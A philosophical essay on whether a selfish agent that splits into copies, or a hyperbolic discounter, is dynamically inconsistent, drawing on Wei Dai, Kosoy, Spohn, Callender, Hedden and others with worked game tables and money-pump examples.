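A closer analogy is a game in which the players must swap sides at move 20. For Anna, who starts as White, "my side" will mean White at first and Black later. If she wants to win, she will hope from the first move that Black wins, and she will spend her early moves weakening White's position while Boris does the same to Black's. Her ranking of the final results stays the same, because she looks ahead to the person she will be when the game ends, and there is only one such person. A predictable change in what "my side" refers to need not upset an agent's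 plans if the agent takes it into account.

Now suppose Boris goes home at move 20 and Anna forks, with one successor taking each side. If a win for Black pays twice as much as a win for White, she wants Black to win as long as she has a stake in both players. After the fork, the successor playing White wants White to win. Looking ahead doesn't remove the conflict this time, because Anna's plan ends with two people who can't both win.

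### Strangers who draw lots

Two selfish strangers, Ruth and Tom, can produce much the same reversal without forking, by drawing lots. The winner chooses either A, which gives the winner 1 unit of pleasure, or B, which gives the loser 2.

Before the draw, each has an even chance of either role. Each can expect half a unit if the chooser will take A and 1 unit if the chooser will take B, so each hopes the chooser will take B. Then Ruth wins the draw and prefers A. Neither the payoffs nor her tastes have changed, and it would be strange to accuse her of dynamic inconsistency. The egoist's expected payoffs are the same as those before the draw if it treats itself as having an even chance of becoming either successor.

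To see how far the likeness goes, ask what Ruth was *planning*. Each stranger can settle beforehand what to do if the lot falls to them, and Ruth's expected pleasure depends on both plans:

| Ruth's plan if she becomes the chooser | Tom plans A | Tom plans B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | ½ | 1½ |
| Take B | 0 | 1 |

Whatever Tom plans, Ruth gains half a unit by planning A, and the same is true of Tom. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating although both would do better if both cooperated. Planning B leaves Ruth worse off if she wins the draw and makes no difference if she loses, because then only Tom's plan matters. Her hope that "the chooser" would take B was about both their plans, and she controlled only her own. She planned all along to take A herself, and she does. If the outcomes are described by name rather than by role, her preferences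 haven't reversed.

The egoist's position is different because it makes one plan for every successor. It can expect 1 unit if it instructs both to take B, and half a unit if it instructs both to take A. It could copy Ruth's favourite arrangement by telling one successor to take A and the other to take B, but it can't choose which one it will become. With an even chance of getting 1½ or 0, it can expect ¾. So it plans B for both, and a successor who takes A departs from a plan that the agent actually made.

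Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with everyone else who bears it. An agent who considers only what its own act would cause has no reason to take the brand. But if all the agents had a common ancestor, Armstrong observes, the ancestor would want them all to take every such brand available. The egoist is a common ancestor making plans for all its copies, whereas Ruth and Tom have no such ancestor.

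The defender could restore the single plan by making the strangers brother and sister, whose father leaves one letter of instructions for whichever of them becomes the chooser. He would write "take B", and a selfish child would ignore him. They would disagree, but neither would be inconsistent. However, the father's concern for his two children is not selfish, whereas the egoist is supposed to care about its successors selfishly. It is hard to find an ordinary case in which one person makes a selfish plan for two people.

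A smaller difference is that Ruth can say "if I become the chooser" before the draw and mean a definite possibility about herself, whereas it is disputed whether the egoist can say this in the same sense. The answer affects whether a probability calculation can explain the egoist's change of ranking.

### Whether a constant rule is enough

*Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, illustrates dynamic inconsistency with a hyperbolic discounter. The discounter also follows one rule throughout, and only the referent of "now" moves. Kaplan's theory treats "I" and "now" alike, so if a fixed rule with a moving referent were enough to clear the chooser of dynamic inconsistency, it would clear the discounter too. Few people who think dynamic inconsistency is a fault would accept that.

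*Where do selfish values come from?* describes a selfish agent that sharpens this objection. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. At the fork, it cares about both successors until one of them observes that it is the chooser, and that one then takes A. Wei Dai's egoist would make the same choices, so an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart by what they choose at the fork. The post classifies this agent as one whose utility function changes, yet the rule for changing it stays fixed. So the claim that "the preference is fixed" can't establish very much on its own.

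To answer the objection, the defender has to find a difference between "I" and "now", and the best candidate is that the successors are distinct people living at the same time. The hyperbolic discounter who takes 10 units on day 10 is the same person who goes without 15 on day 11, so both the gain and the loss are hers. When the chooser takes A, it loses nothing, and the loss falls on the other successor, who is alive at that moment and objects. Two people who want different things at the same time have a conflict of interest, as Anna and Boris do over their game.

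The defender can turn this into a test by keeping the people the agent cares about fixed and checking whether its ranking still changes. The discounter's ranking flips even though she cares about the same woman on day 0 and day 10. The egoist cares about two people and the chooser about one, but for any fixed group, the selfish rule always ranks a larger total of pleasure above a smaller one.

A critic can reply that the test assumes what it is meant to prove. "Those who will continue me" is measured from a point that moves, just as "days from now" is. The other successor's weight falls from 1 to 0 at the fork, a steeper change than any in the discounter's weights. The defender thinks the weight is 0 because the other successor is in fact somebody else, while the critic sees the 0 as one more effect of perspective. Comparing "I" with "now" can't settle this, because the two sides disagree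 about whether the boundary between persons matters in a way that the boundary between days does not.

The defender also has to explain why the egoist's plan has no authority over the chooser. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni treats a person at a later time as a different decision-maker, whose success should be judged from that later perspective. An earlier self's intention does not oblige the later self to follow it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow that norm. The earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but forming an intention does not do that. From the chooser's perspective, 1 unit is better than none, so taking A is a success.

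For this defender, however, the argument applies too widely. DiGiovanni applies it to any two times in an ordinary life, so it seems to excuse the hyperbolic discounter as well as the chooser. A defender who wants to fault only the discounter can use the argument only where the later decision-maker is a different person from the earlier one in some stronger sense than the discounter is ten days later.

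Armstrong's main example, the Sleeping Beauty problem, helps test how much of that stronger sense comes from living at the same time. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday. If a coin has landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Armstrong thinks it is not obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three. He finds it even less obvious if the experimenters instead create two Beauties in separate rooms. Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's share a body and never coexist. If Monday's Beauty keeps the chocolate, the defender can't say that she has a conflict of interest with a contemporary, and has to argue that forgetting one day turned her into someone else. That is much harder to believe than that the Beauties in separate rooms are two people. Living at the same time is therefore good evidence that the successors are distinct,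 though it may not be what makes them distinct.

The reply is incomplete even when the successors live at the same time, because it concerns their relation to each other, while the charge of inconsistency concerns the egoist and the chooser, who live at different times. If the chooser continues the egoist closely enough for the egoist to count the chooser's pleasure as its own, a critic can say that one agent planned B and then took A. The defender's best answer is that the other successor continues the egoist equally well and still wants B, so the agent has no single later preference that could conflict with its plan. But to give this answer, the defender must drop the assumption behind all the standard tests that an agent has only one later self to compare with the earlier one.

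## The view that the reversal is a real inconsistency

The defender of the fixed preference relies heavily on the two successors being distinct people who live at the same time. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, thinks this makes little difference. In the comments on Wei Dai's 2023 post about decision theory puzzles, she compares an agent whose copies disagree to a hyperbolic discounter and says a rational agent would overcome either kind of disagreement.

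### Copies in different places and at different times

Kosoy was responding to Wei Dai's list of open problems, which begins with the instability of indexical values. Her response used infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel. The AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) introduces the framework as a theory of "naturalized induction", meaning how an agent should learn about a world it is part of.

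An agent in this framework can care only about its own observations, so it sounds like Wei Dai's egoist. But if several copies of it exist at once, each values the others as much as itself, so the chooser would take B. Someone might object that people would favour themselves over their copies. Kosoy replies that "it is always sensible to precommit to care about your copies", so people who don't are being irrational.

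If the mistake is failing to precommit, the egoist made it, and this argument doesn't show that an uncommitted chooser makes a further mistake by taking A. Similarly, someone who should have insured his house last year has no reason to pay last year's premium now.

Kosoy compares the reversal to hyperbolic discounting and describes both as disagreements about values between copies of you. The discounter's copies exist at different times, while the egoist's exist in different places. She grants that such disagreements may accurately describe human psychology, but says that rational agents should be able to resolve them by "internal negotiations" and become fully coherent. On this account, the fault lies in the conflicting values themselves, so the chooser is partly at fault.

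But coherence alone would not make an agent share. Kosoy's framework seems to imply a "monotonicity principle", which she considers a more serious problem than indexical values. One way to live with the principle, which she dislikes, is to accept that only the best-off of your copies matters. Such an agent would never reverse its preference in Wei Dai's case, because the best-off copy gets 2 under B and 1 under A, both before and after the fork. But it would also prefer (3, 0) to (2, 2).

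### A rule about "now" that never changes

The comparison is persuasive because the hyperbolic discounter's rule about "now" never changes either, yet economists still call her inconsistent. But Kosoy asks more of the egoist than economists ask of the discounter. The discounter only has to make her discount rate constant, however impatient she is, while the egoist's successors would have to stop being selfish towards each other.

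The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn describes impatience in much the same way as the defender describes selfishness. In an example from his *Indexical utility* (2024), getting $100 in a week always has a utility of 10 for you, and getting it in six days always has a utility of 11. So $100 due on 8 November has a utility of 10 on 1 November and 11 on 2 November. The utilities of events described by how far they are from now stay constant, which is what Spohn means by time invariance, while the utilities of dated events change simply because time passes.

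Yet he also argues that constant indexical utilities have to follow an exponential curve. His argument concerns someone who isn't sure what day it is. Let *u*(*n*) be the utility of getting some good *n* days from now, and *v*(*t*) the utility of getting it on calendar date *t*. If you know that date *t* is *n* days away, then *v*(*t*) = *u*(*n*). If you think it is *n* days away with probability *x* and *n* + 1 days away otherwise, you take the average:

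- *v*(*t*) = *x* · *u*(*n*) + (1 − *x*) · *u*(*n* + 1)
- *v*(*t* + 1) = *x* · *u*(*n* + 1) + (1 − *x*) · *u*(*n* + 2)

Suppose the good will arrive a day later than *t*. If you knew *t* was *n* days away, the good would keep a fraction *u*(*n* + 1)/*u*(*n*) of its value. If you knew *t* was *n* + 1 days away, it would keep *u*(*n* + 2)/*u*(*n* + 1). Spohn assumes that the fraction for someone unsure which is true must equal one of these two, because he sees no reason for a discount rate to depend on how sure you are of the date. But the averages above give a fraction strictly between the two, unless the two are equal. The two must therefore be equal, and since this holds for every *n*, the good loses the same proportion of its value with each extra day.

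The hyperbolic discounter violates Spohn's assumption. If she knows that date *t* is tomorrow, delaying the good by another day leaves it with 2/3 of its value. If she knows that *t* is the day after tomorrow, the same delay leaves it with 3/4. If she thinks the two equally likely, *v*(*t*) is 5/12 and *v*(*t* + 1) is 7/24, so the delay leaves the good with 0.7 of its value.

She could reply that her values and her uncertainty imply 0.7, and that she has no other reason to want 2/3 or 3/4. This seems a good reply, because the argument depends mostly on the assumption. Spohn denies that this begs the question, but he is unsure whether his argument adds much to the older ones, since people seldom plan their consumption without knowing the date. He suggests that it may be enough to imagine not knowing it.

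Even if the argument fails, it shows why the defender needs a further argument. Spohn argues from indexical utilities that never change to a norm that some of them violate.

Spohn limits the argument to time. If it were extended to "I", each successor would have to be impartial, much as Kosoy wants. Suppose a successor doesn't yet know whether it is Left or Right, and gives its own pleasure a weight of 1 and the other's a smaller weight, *w*. If it is Left, a unit of pleasure for Right is worth *w* times as much to it as a unit for Left. If it is Right, the ratio is 1/*w*. If it thinks it is equally likely to be either, the two units are worth the same, so the ratio is 1. The counterpart of Spohn's assumption requires the ratio to be either *w* or 1/*w*, which is possible only if *w* is 1.

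But the same reasoning applies to any two people who have forgotten who they are, including Nolan's amnesiacs. It would forbid selfishness between strangers, and few people who fault the chooser want to accept that conclusion. Either Spohn's assumption is too strong, or it holds for days but not for persons, in which case "I" and "now" are less alike than Kosoy's comparison requires.

### Whether the impatient are at fault

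The comparison shows that the chooser is irrational only if the hyperbolic discounter is irrational. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender makes the best case he can that she is, then rejects it.

An event's date seems an arbitrary reason to care about it more or less, so preferences should stay the same when all dates, including the date of choice, shift by the same amount. This supports time invariance. A trader could also exploit someone whose ranking of dated rewards reverses, which supports time consistency. Halevy showed that time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity, which gives exponential discounting under some standard axioms. The egoist's rule already satisfies the counterpart of time invariance, so a critic who applies these arguments to copies has to rely on the threat of exploitation.

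Callender thinks this threat of exploitation is weak. Only someone who knows that the discounter will change her mind, and at what prices, can exploit her. She may never meet such a person, and it may be rational for her to assume she won't. Philosophers have also argued for decades over whether being open to a sure loss makes a person's beliefs irrational, and Callender thinks the inference is at least as doubtful for preferences.

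Callender also doubts that later preferences need to match earlier ones. Tastes change, people learn and forget, and even the self may change. A man who said he bought a bright orange car because he would have wanted one ten years ago would seem strange rather than rational. But Callender allows that we might expect some match if the earlier self correctly foresaw everything that happened in between. He also grants that exponential discounting is the right standard for someone setting an alarm at night, who will be roughly the same person in the morning and still want an income.

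The fork is closer to the alarm case than to the car case, because the egoist foresees everything and neither successor has aged or acquired a new taste. Callender notes that steep hyperbolic discounting may serve people well if they face high mortality or don't know where their next meal will come from. That defense doesn't apply to the chooser, who knows exactly what each option yields. The only one of Callender's doubts that clearly helps the chooser is whether the chooser is "roughly the same person" as the egoist, and the critic disputes that doubt.

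One of Callender's complaints even works against the chooser. His favourite ice cream was once coffee and is now chocolate, but one could say that he has always preferred whichever flavour he most enjoys. He objects that people can find a constant preference "lurking in Platonic heaven" behind any change this way. A critic can object in the same way to describing the egoist and the chooser as both wanting "more pleasure for me". The objection is weaker here, though, because Wei Dai specified the rule before the choice, and it correctly predicts what either successor would do in the chooser's place.

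Callender ends by suggesting that we treat discounting over time like discounting over space. People prefer to live far from rubbish dumps and close to hiking trails, but nobody thinks they have a pure preference about distance. Their reasons, some good and some bad, concern smells, noise and roads. Kosoy does the reverse, judging copies in different places by a standard that economists devised for different times. If Callender is right, we should ask why the chooser gives the other successor's pleasure no weight. The chooser does so because they will never feel that pleasure, which is a better reason than most people have for preferring today's pleasure to tomorrow's.

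Experiments on people may not help much with the comparison. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) reports that choices about delayed money follow the hyperbolic pattern, but so, nearly, do choices in tasks that need similar calculations and involve no delay. The pattern is strongly associated with inconsistent choices and with people's uncertainty about their own answers, and it grows when the experimenters make the task more complex. This suggests that much measured impatience comes from mistakes in working out what a delayed reward is worth. That counts against Callender's more charitable reading of the evidence, but it doesn't help Kosoy, because the chooser makes no such mistake when it compares 1 unit with none. The right comparison is with the textbook discounter, who reverses despite calculating perfectly.

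### When both successors choose

Critics can also try to show that selfish copying leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose that after the fork each successor, not just one, chooses between 1 unit for itself and 2 for the other. Each successor's pleasure then depends on both choices:

| This successor's choice | Other successor takes A | Other successor takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1 | 3 |
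| Take B | 0 | 2 |

Each successor gets 1 unit more by taking A than by taking B, whatever the other does. If both take A, they get 1 unit each, but if both took B, they would get 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the egoist would have wanted both to take B.

But two selfish strangers in the same game would also end up with 1 unit each. Both would regret the result, though neither would have changed her mind. The strangers had no shared past in which to settle the matter, whereas the egoist could have made arrangements for both successors. It's fair to criticize an egoist who neglected to do so, but that doesn't make either successor's choice inconsistent.

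The egoist before the fork and each successor after it prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1), so they don't disagree about these two outcomes, even though the result is (1, 1). If the successors could sign an enforceable contract to take B, both would.

They may not need a contract. Since they have the same memories and dispositions, each may expect the other to choose as it does. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. As abramdemski and JoshuaFox note, it can recommend cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if the players think their decisions are correlated enough, though this is irrational under standard game theory. Let *p* be the probability that the other successor makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected value of taking A is then 1 + 2(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, and that of taking B is 2*p*. B is better if *p* is more than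 3/4, which seems a modest requirement for exact copies in identical rooms. Causal decision theory still recommends A, because neither successor's choice affects the other's.

Successors who reason evidentially end up with (2, 2) but are as selfish as before. If one of them later faced Wei Dai's original choice, in which the other successor has nothing to decide, it would take A against the egoist's wishes. So copies can reverse their preferences without ending up at (1, 1), and even strangers whose preferences never changed can end up there. The loss shows that selfish people lose out when they could help each other but can neither make a deal nor count on each other to act alike, so it is not evidence of dynamic inconsistency.

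Kosoy's hope for internal negotiation is most plausible when both successors have something to offer. Elsewhere in the same discussion, she sketches how agents might bargain, though she admits that some of what she had said about it was half-baked. Each agent first demands the best payoff it could get, then gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can guarantee its members' demands. In the game above, each successor would start by demanding 3, which they can't both have. If they lower their demands at the same pace, they will reach 2, which they can both get by taking B.

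She expects very similar agents to cooperate in this way in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. But she adds that dissimilar agents might both defect, and that with three or more players, even identical agents can miss an arrangement that would have been better for all of them. An agent that splits into five therefore has less assurance of cooperation than one that splits into two. A similar failure can occur within a single life. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes how distrust between an agent's "temporal instances", meaning the agent at different times, can bring them into conflict and lead to a stable pattern of self-punishment.

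Negotiating after the fork doesn't help in Wei Dai's case, because the chooser can get 1 unit by taking A, whatever anyone else wants, and the other successor has nothing to offer in return for B. In Kosoy's haggling, every agent gets at least as much as it can guarantee for itself, so the chooser must get its 1 unit, which only A provides. The discounter is in the same position on day 10, because her day-0 self is no longer there to offer her anything. In both cases, the earlier agent has to commit in advance.

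### Paying for a commitment and then for release

Suppose again that only one successor chooses. Before the fork, a trader offers to bind the chooser to B at a cost of 0.1 units to each successor. The egoist accepts, because the total is 1.8 with the binding and 1 without it. After the fork, the trader offers to release the chooser for 0.5. The chooser pays, because it ends up with 0.4 if it pays and takes A, and with −0.1 if it stays bound.

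| What happens | Chooser | Other successor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding, chooser takes A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binding holds, chooser takes B | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Binding, then release, chooser takes A | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The successors end up with (0.4, −0.1), whereas doing nothing would have given them (1, 0). Both are worse off, and the trader has taken 0.7. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all.

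Unlike the result (1, 1), this loss depends on the reversal. If the egoist and the chooser both preferred B, the chooser would not pay for release. If they both preferred A, the egoist would not pay for the binding. The trader could do the same to the hyperbolic discounter by charging her on day 0 to lock in the 15 units and then up to 2.5 more on day 10 to let her take the 10 instead.

Under the test that abramdemski and JoshuaFox use, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit itself early, it strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make when the time came. If the egoist and the chooser count as one agent, the egoist's willingness to pay for the binding also meets this test.

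But an egoist who thinks ahead will not lose 0.7. It knows that a bound chooser would pay up to 1 unit for release, so a binding with an exit price of 0.5 would leave its successors with a total of 0.3. It therefore declines the offer, and the chooser takes A. Strotz recommends this kind of planning to anyone who foresees his own change of mind. The egoist loses to the trader only if it mispredicts the chooser, and in Wei Dai's case it knows exactly what the chooser will want.

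Foresight doesn't prevent every loss. If release cost more than 1 unit, the chooser would remain bound, and a prudent egoist would buy the binding and end up with (−0.1, 1.9). An agent whose successors cared about each other would get (0, 2) without buying the binding, which is better for both. A critic can fairly attribute the difference to the conflict. But people accept such losses without being irrational. For example, two strangers in business together may pay a lawyer to draw up a contract that two old friends would not need.

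Strangers can lose to the trader too. Before Ruth and Tom draw lots, each might pay 0.1 to bind whoever wins to B. Ruth then wins, pays 0.5 for release and takes A. She ends up with 0.4 and Tom with −0.1, the same as the successors. Both were short-sighted to pay for a binding that the winner could undo for only 0.5, but nobody would conclude that Ruth and Tom were one inconsistent agent. The trader profited from a conflict of interest between the winner and the loser.

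Some philosophers reject this kind of evidence even when one person makes all the payments. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that a theory of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than ordinary actions. He uses this idea to rebut money-pump arguments, which infer what people should prefer from how rational agents would behave over time. In the copying case, the egoist decides to buy the binding and the chooser decides to buy the release, but neither decides to do both. DiGiovanni likewise attributes a loss over time to the decisions of two agents, neither of whom fully controls the result.

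Others hold people responsible for the combined effect of their choices, but only under certain conditions. *Dynamic Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is mainly about people whose choices over time serve their own "large-scale, ongoing concerns" badly. It allows that if someone is so fragmented over time that she has no such concerns, inconsistent choices may be inevitable. The egoist cared about the total, but neither successor does. The chooser still cares about its own pleasure, and the other successor wants B because B benefits itself.

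The trader's profit therefore shows that the egoist and the chooser rank A and B in opposite orders, and that an egoist who expects to fork should plan for this. It would show irrationality in a single agent only if the egoist and the chooser were the same agent in whatever sense makes one answerable for the other's plans. Kosoy assumes something like this when she calls the parties to both kinds of disagreement "copies of you". The assumption is easy to accept for the discounter, because the woman who paid on day 0 is the one who has lost money on day 10. In the copying case, part of the loss falls on the other successor, who paid 0.1 for a promise that the chooser then paid to get out of.

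## The view that earlier and later selves owe each other no consistency

The charge of inconsistency assumes that a person must answer now for the plans she made earlier. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), denies this even for people who live ordinary lives. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden thinks that, where rationality is concerned, two time-slices of one person are related no differently from time-slices of two different people. The view has two parts:

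- **Synchronicity:** the attitudes you should have now don't depend directly on those you have at other times.
- **Impartiality:** your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's.

Past attitudes can still matter indirectly, by leaving memories that are part of your present state of mind. Impartiality concerns how much authority other attitudes have over yours, so an agent can satisfy it while caring about nobody else's pleasure.

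Hedden's example is a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches to a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without any new evidence. At a conference in Frankfurt, different physicists hold the same range of interpretations. Frank seems irrational and they don't. Hedden thinks this is because Frank has the same evidence all day while the physicists have different evidence, and not, as one would naturally assume, because Frank is one person and they are many. On his view, if the physicists shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too.

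### Pre, Lefty and Righty

Hedden's main argument uses a case of forking. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body, vaporises it and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Hedden argues that we can work out what Lefty should believe without settling that question.

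Suppose Pre reasonably thought that if the clock read one o'clock on arrival, there was a 90 per cent chance that a power cut had delayed the machine. Lefty arrives with all of Pre's memories and sees that the clock reads one o'clock. She should be 90 per cent confident that there was a power cut, whether or not she is Pre. But conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating beliefs, gives this answer only if she is Pre. Under that rule, a person who learns E should become as confident of H as she previously was of H given E. If Lefty has only just come into existence, she has no previous confidence to which the rule could apply.

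Hedden concludes that the basic rules of rationality don't refer to personal identity. He proposes replacing conditionalisation with the rule that people should believe whatever their total evidence now supports, and he argues that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. Someone who follows this rule will have stable beliefs as long as her evidence is stable, though no rule requires her to agree with her earlier self.

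Hedden also argues that rationality depends on a person's perspective, which consists of her present mental states. In a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, the guardians replace your memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. If you go by the mountains, you are certain of your route on the way, but Hedden thinks your confidence should fall to one half when you arrive, because you would have the same memories either way.

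Schwarz, however, argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that someone whose evidence about her position in the world gets worse should keep the beliefs that her better evidence supported. One of his reasons is that dropping them would foreseeably make her beliefs less accurate. This reason doesn't carry over to the fork, because the egoist's preference for B is neither more nor less accurate than the chooser's preference for A.

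### From beliefs to preferences

*Time-Slice Rationality* covers only beliefs, but the argument has a counterpart for preferences. Suppose Lefty has to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 for Righty. If the argument carries over, we can judge her choice without knowing whether she is the same person as Pre.

Identity may still affect what a selfish agent wants. Pre may prefer B only because she expects to be Righty as well as Lefty. Synchronicity allows this, since her expectation is part of her state of mind at the time. But it excludes a rule that Lefty must rank the options as Pre did because they are the same person.

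The egoist and the chooser still rank A and B in opposite orders, so the case remains dynamically inconsistent under the standard tests. But neither has broken a rule, because no rule requires their rankings to match. Someone might object that people should care about their later selves. Hedden replies that any such concern should be part of a person's present preferences, so no extra rule is needed. The egoist's preference for B already reflects its concern for its successors.

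This defence doesn't depend on a preference that stays the same. Hedden discusses a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that gives $50,000 of it to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. At each age he prefers to make the donation available to him then, whatever he does at the other age. Yet at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, because the two would cancel out.

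The nobleman's values really do change. Hedden doesn't need to claim that the nobleman always wants "my cause" to win, which is the kind of hidden constancy that Callender complained about. In Hedden's view, "ought" applies only to decisions that a person can make now, and each donation can be a reasonable decision when the nobleman makes it. The young nobleman is at fault only if he believes that deciding to donate early and never late would settle the matter for good, and he doesn't make that decision.

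The same holds for copying. Suppose the egoist had been generous before the fork and the copying machine had made the chooser selfish. A defender of the fixed preference would have to admit that it had changed. Under Hedden's view, this chooser would be as excusable as Wei Dai's chooser.

But his full theory may not excuse either of them. Hedden extends it to preferences in a book that Lenman (2017) reviews in *Reasons without Humans*. In the book, Hedden rejects the principle that a rational person's preferences between fully specified possible worlds never change. He proposes instead that only one set of such preferences is rational given a body of evidence, and he favours a stronger version, on which only one set is rational whatever the evidence. He argues that an ideally rational agent would be certain which of two worlds was better.

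Suppose B (0, 2) is better than A (1, 0) because it contains more pleasure. The strong version would then require both the egoist and the chooser to prefer B. The chooser would be wrong to take A, just as a stranger would be wrong to keep 1 unit for herself when she could give someone else 2. Both would be at fault for being selfish, and the chooser's disagreement with the egoist would not be a further fault.

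Anyone who wants to excuse the chooser can accept Synchronicity and Impartiality without this further principle. But they then have no grounds to criticize the diner who switches from fish to lamb for no reason. Evidence can keep a rational person's beliefs stable, but nothing comparable keeps her preferences stable unless there is also one right set of preferences.

### Rational at every moment

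Economists' usual definition of rationality supports a similar view. Under it, an agent is rational if its preferences are complete, reflexive and transitive, and it chooses what it most prefers. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that a hyperbolic discounter can meet this standard every day of her life. The paper compares her disagreement with her past self to a disagreement between two people, which needn't make either of them irrational.

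The egoist and the chooser also pass. The egoist ranks an outcome (*x*, *y*) by the total, *x* + *y*, and the chooser ranks it by its own share, *x*. Ranking outcomes by a number makes any two of them comparable and rules out cycles, so both rankings are complete and transitive.

Miller and Yampolskiy describe a fork in their discussion of artificial general intelligence. An AI copies itself and sends the copy to another solar system at close to the speed of light, so less time passes for the copy than for the original. If the two AIs' preferences depend on how much time has passed, they may want different trade-offs when the copy returns, though each could still meet the economists' standard.

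This standard applies to one ranking at a time, so a conflict between two rankings can't violate it, and the fickle diner meets it too. A critic who believes rationality includes rules across time will say that the economists' list is too short. Miller and Yampolskiy also deny that a rational agent can be content with its later self's different choices, since its present preferences already cover how those choices should go. The egoist can thus have good reason to stop the chooser from taking A even if taking it would be rational for the chooser.

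### Intending an act and binding a later self

DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue that dynamic consistency is not a requirement of rationality. His main example is Transparent Newcomb, in which you can take one or both of two transparent boxes. One holds a small prize, and the other holds $1 million only if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the small prize behind even after seeing the million. Beforehand, you would like to be someone who leaves the small prize. But when you are looking at the million, taking both boxes gets you more.

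In Transparent Newcomb, you might try to solve the problem by intending to leave the small prize. DiGiovanni thinks people overestimate what such intentions can do. Most everyday intentions lead smoothly to action, either because nothing relevant changes in the meantime or because the "intention" was really a decision that already fixed what the person would do. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym also finds it easier to stay and exercise than to go home. In Transparent Newcomb, the later self has new information and a real choice, and nothing like this holds it to the plan. If the earlier self can't bind the later one, DiGiovanni blames that inability, not the later self's choice.

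The egoist's intention that the chooser take B is just as weak, because the chooser knows its role, has a choice to make, and gains nothing by following the plan. If the egoist had rigged the machine to allow only B, the plan would succeed, but only because the chooser would have nothing to decide.

However, DiGiovanni assumes that the earlier and later selves share their values and differ only in their evidence. Both want the million, and a loss over time is a sequence of acts that leaves things worse by those shared values. The egoist and the chooser share no ranking of (1, 0) and (0, 2), so when the chooser takes A, there is no loss in this sense. This makes the chooser easier to excuse, because if a plan has no authority over a later self with the same values, it can hardly have more over one with different values. The lack of a shared ranking also makes the egoist's position worse. People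 can usually trust their later selves without binding them because those selves want much the same things, and the egoist can't rely on that.

### Rules for thinking and planning over time

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) argues that Hedden's reasoning resembles Zeno's paradox of the arrow. A flying arrow doesn't move at any single instant, but it doesn't follow that it never moves. Likewise, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at an instant, only over an interval. Even if a person's present state of mind settles what she should believe at each moment, there may be further rules about how she should think over a stretch of time, which Podgorski proposes govern processes such as reasoning.

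Podgorski imagines a friend, Minnie, who breaks every promise except those she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and Minnie promises to come to his party. He starts to form a belief about whether she will come, but the moment he finishes, he will forget the date. His remaining evidence will then suggest that she isn't coming. Podgorski thinks he should still form the belief that she is coming, because he should respond to the evidence he has while he is thinking.

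His rules don't require a theory of personal identity, since they apply wherever one mental state causes the next in the right way. Suppose Pre is halfway through a proof when the machine scans her, and Lefty and Righty both finish it. We can judge the whole piece of reasoning along either branch without deciding whether Lefty or Righty is Pre.

Podgorski discusses only beliefs, and it isn't obvious that the chooser would break a similar rule for preferences. The chooser came to prefer A because it was selfish and realised that it was the chooser, unlike the person in Podgorski's example, whose attitudes are rearranged by a bolt of lightning. To fault the chooser, a critic needs a more specific rule, such as one against abandoning a plan without a good reason, and the chooser can answer that it would get nothing from B. Hedden's defenders could even accept rules about reasoning, provided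 the rules matter only because following them tends to give people better attitudes at particular moments.

Lenman's objection fits preferences better. Hedden thinks stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful but not required by rationality. Lenman replies that practical reason aims at things nobody can achieve in a moment. For Aristotle the aim is a settled state of flourishing, and for Hume it may be a life that one can approve of when looking back on it as a whole.

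Lenman also accuses Hedden of relying on the kind of rule Hedden rejects. To show that some preferences are irrational in themselves, Hedden borrows Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, but cares about it as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Lenman thinks this seems irrational because the man's attitude to the same pain changes, and that if he were just as indifferent on Tuesday itself, he would be too strange for us to confidently call irrational. Hedden can answer that on Monday the man already treats two equal future pains differently because of the day of the week, and that we can criticise this without waiting for Tuesday. The chooser's preference is less arbitrary, since the chooser will feel its own pleasure but not the other successor's.

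If there are no rules of rationality across time, something else must explain why breaking a plan so often looks irrational. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality ...*, suggests that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. On an imaginary game show, you put a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday, then change your mind a moment later and take the skiing holiday without the voucher. This looks foolish, partly because you could have hidden your change of heart by taking the beach holiday. If you had lost the voucher to a die roll that everyone saw, you would have had nothing to hide and would not look foolish.

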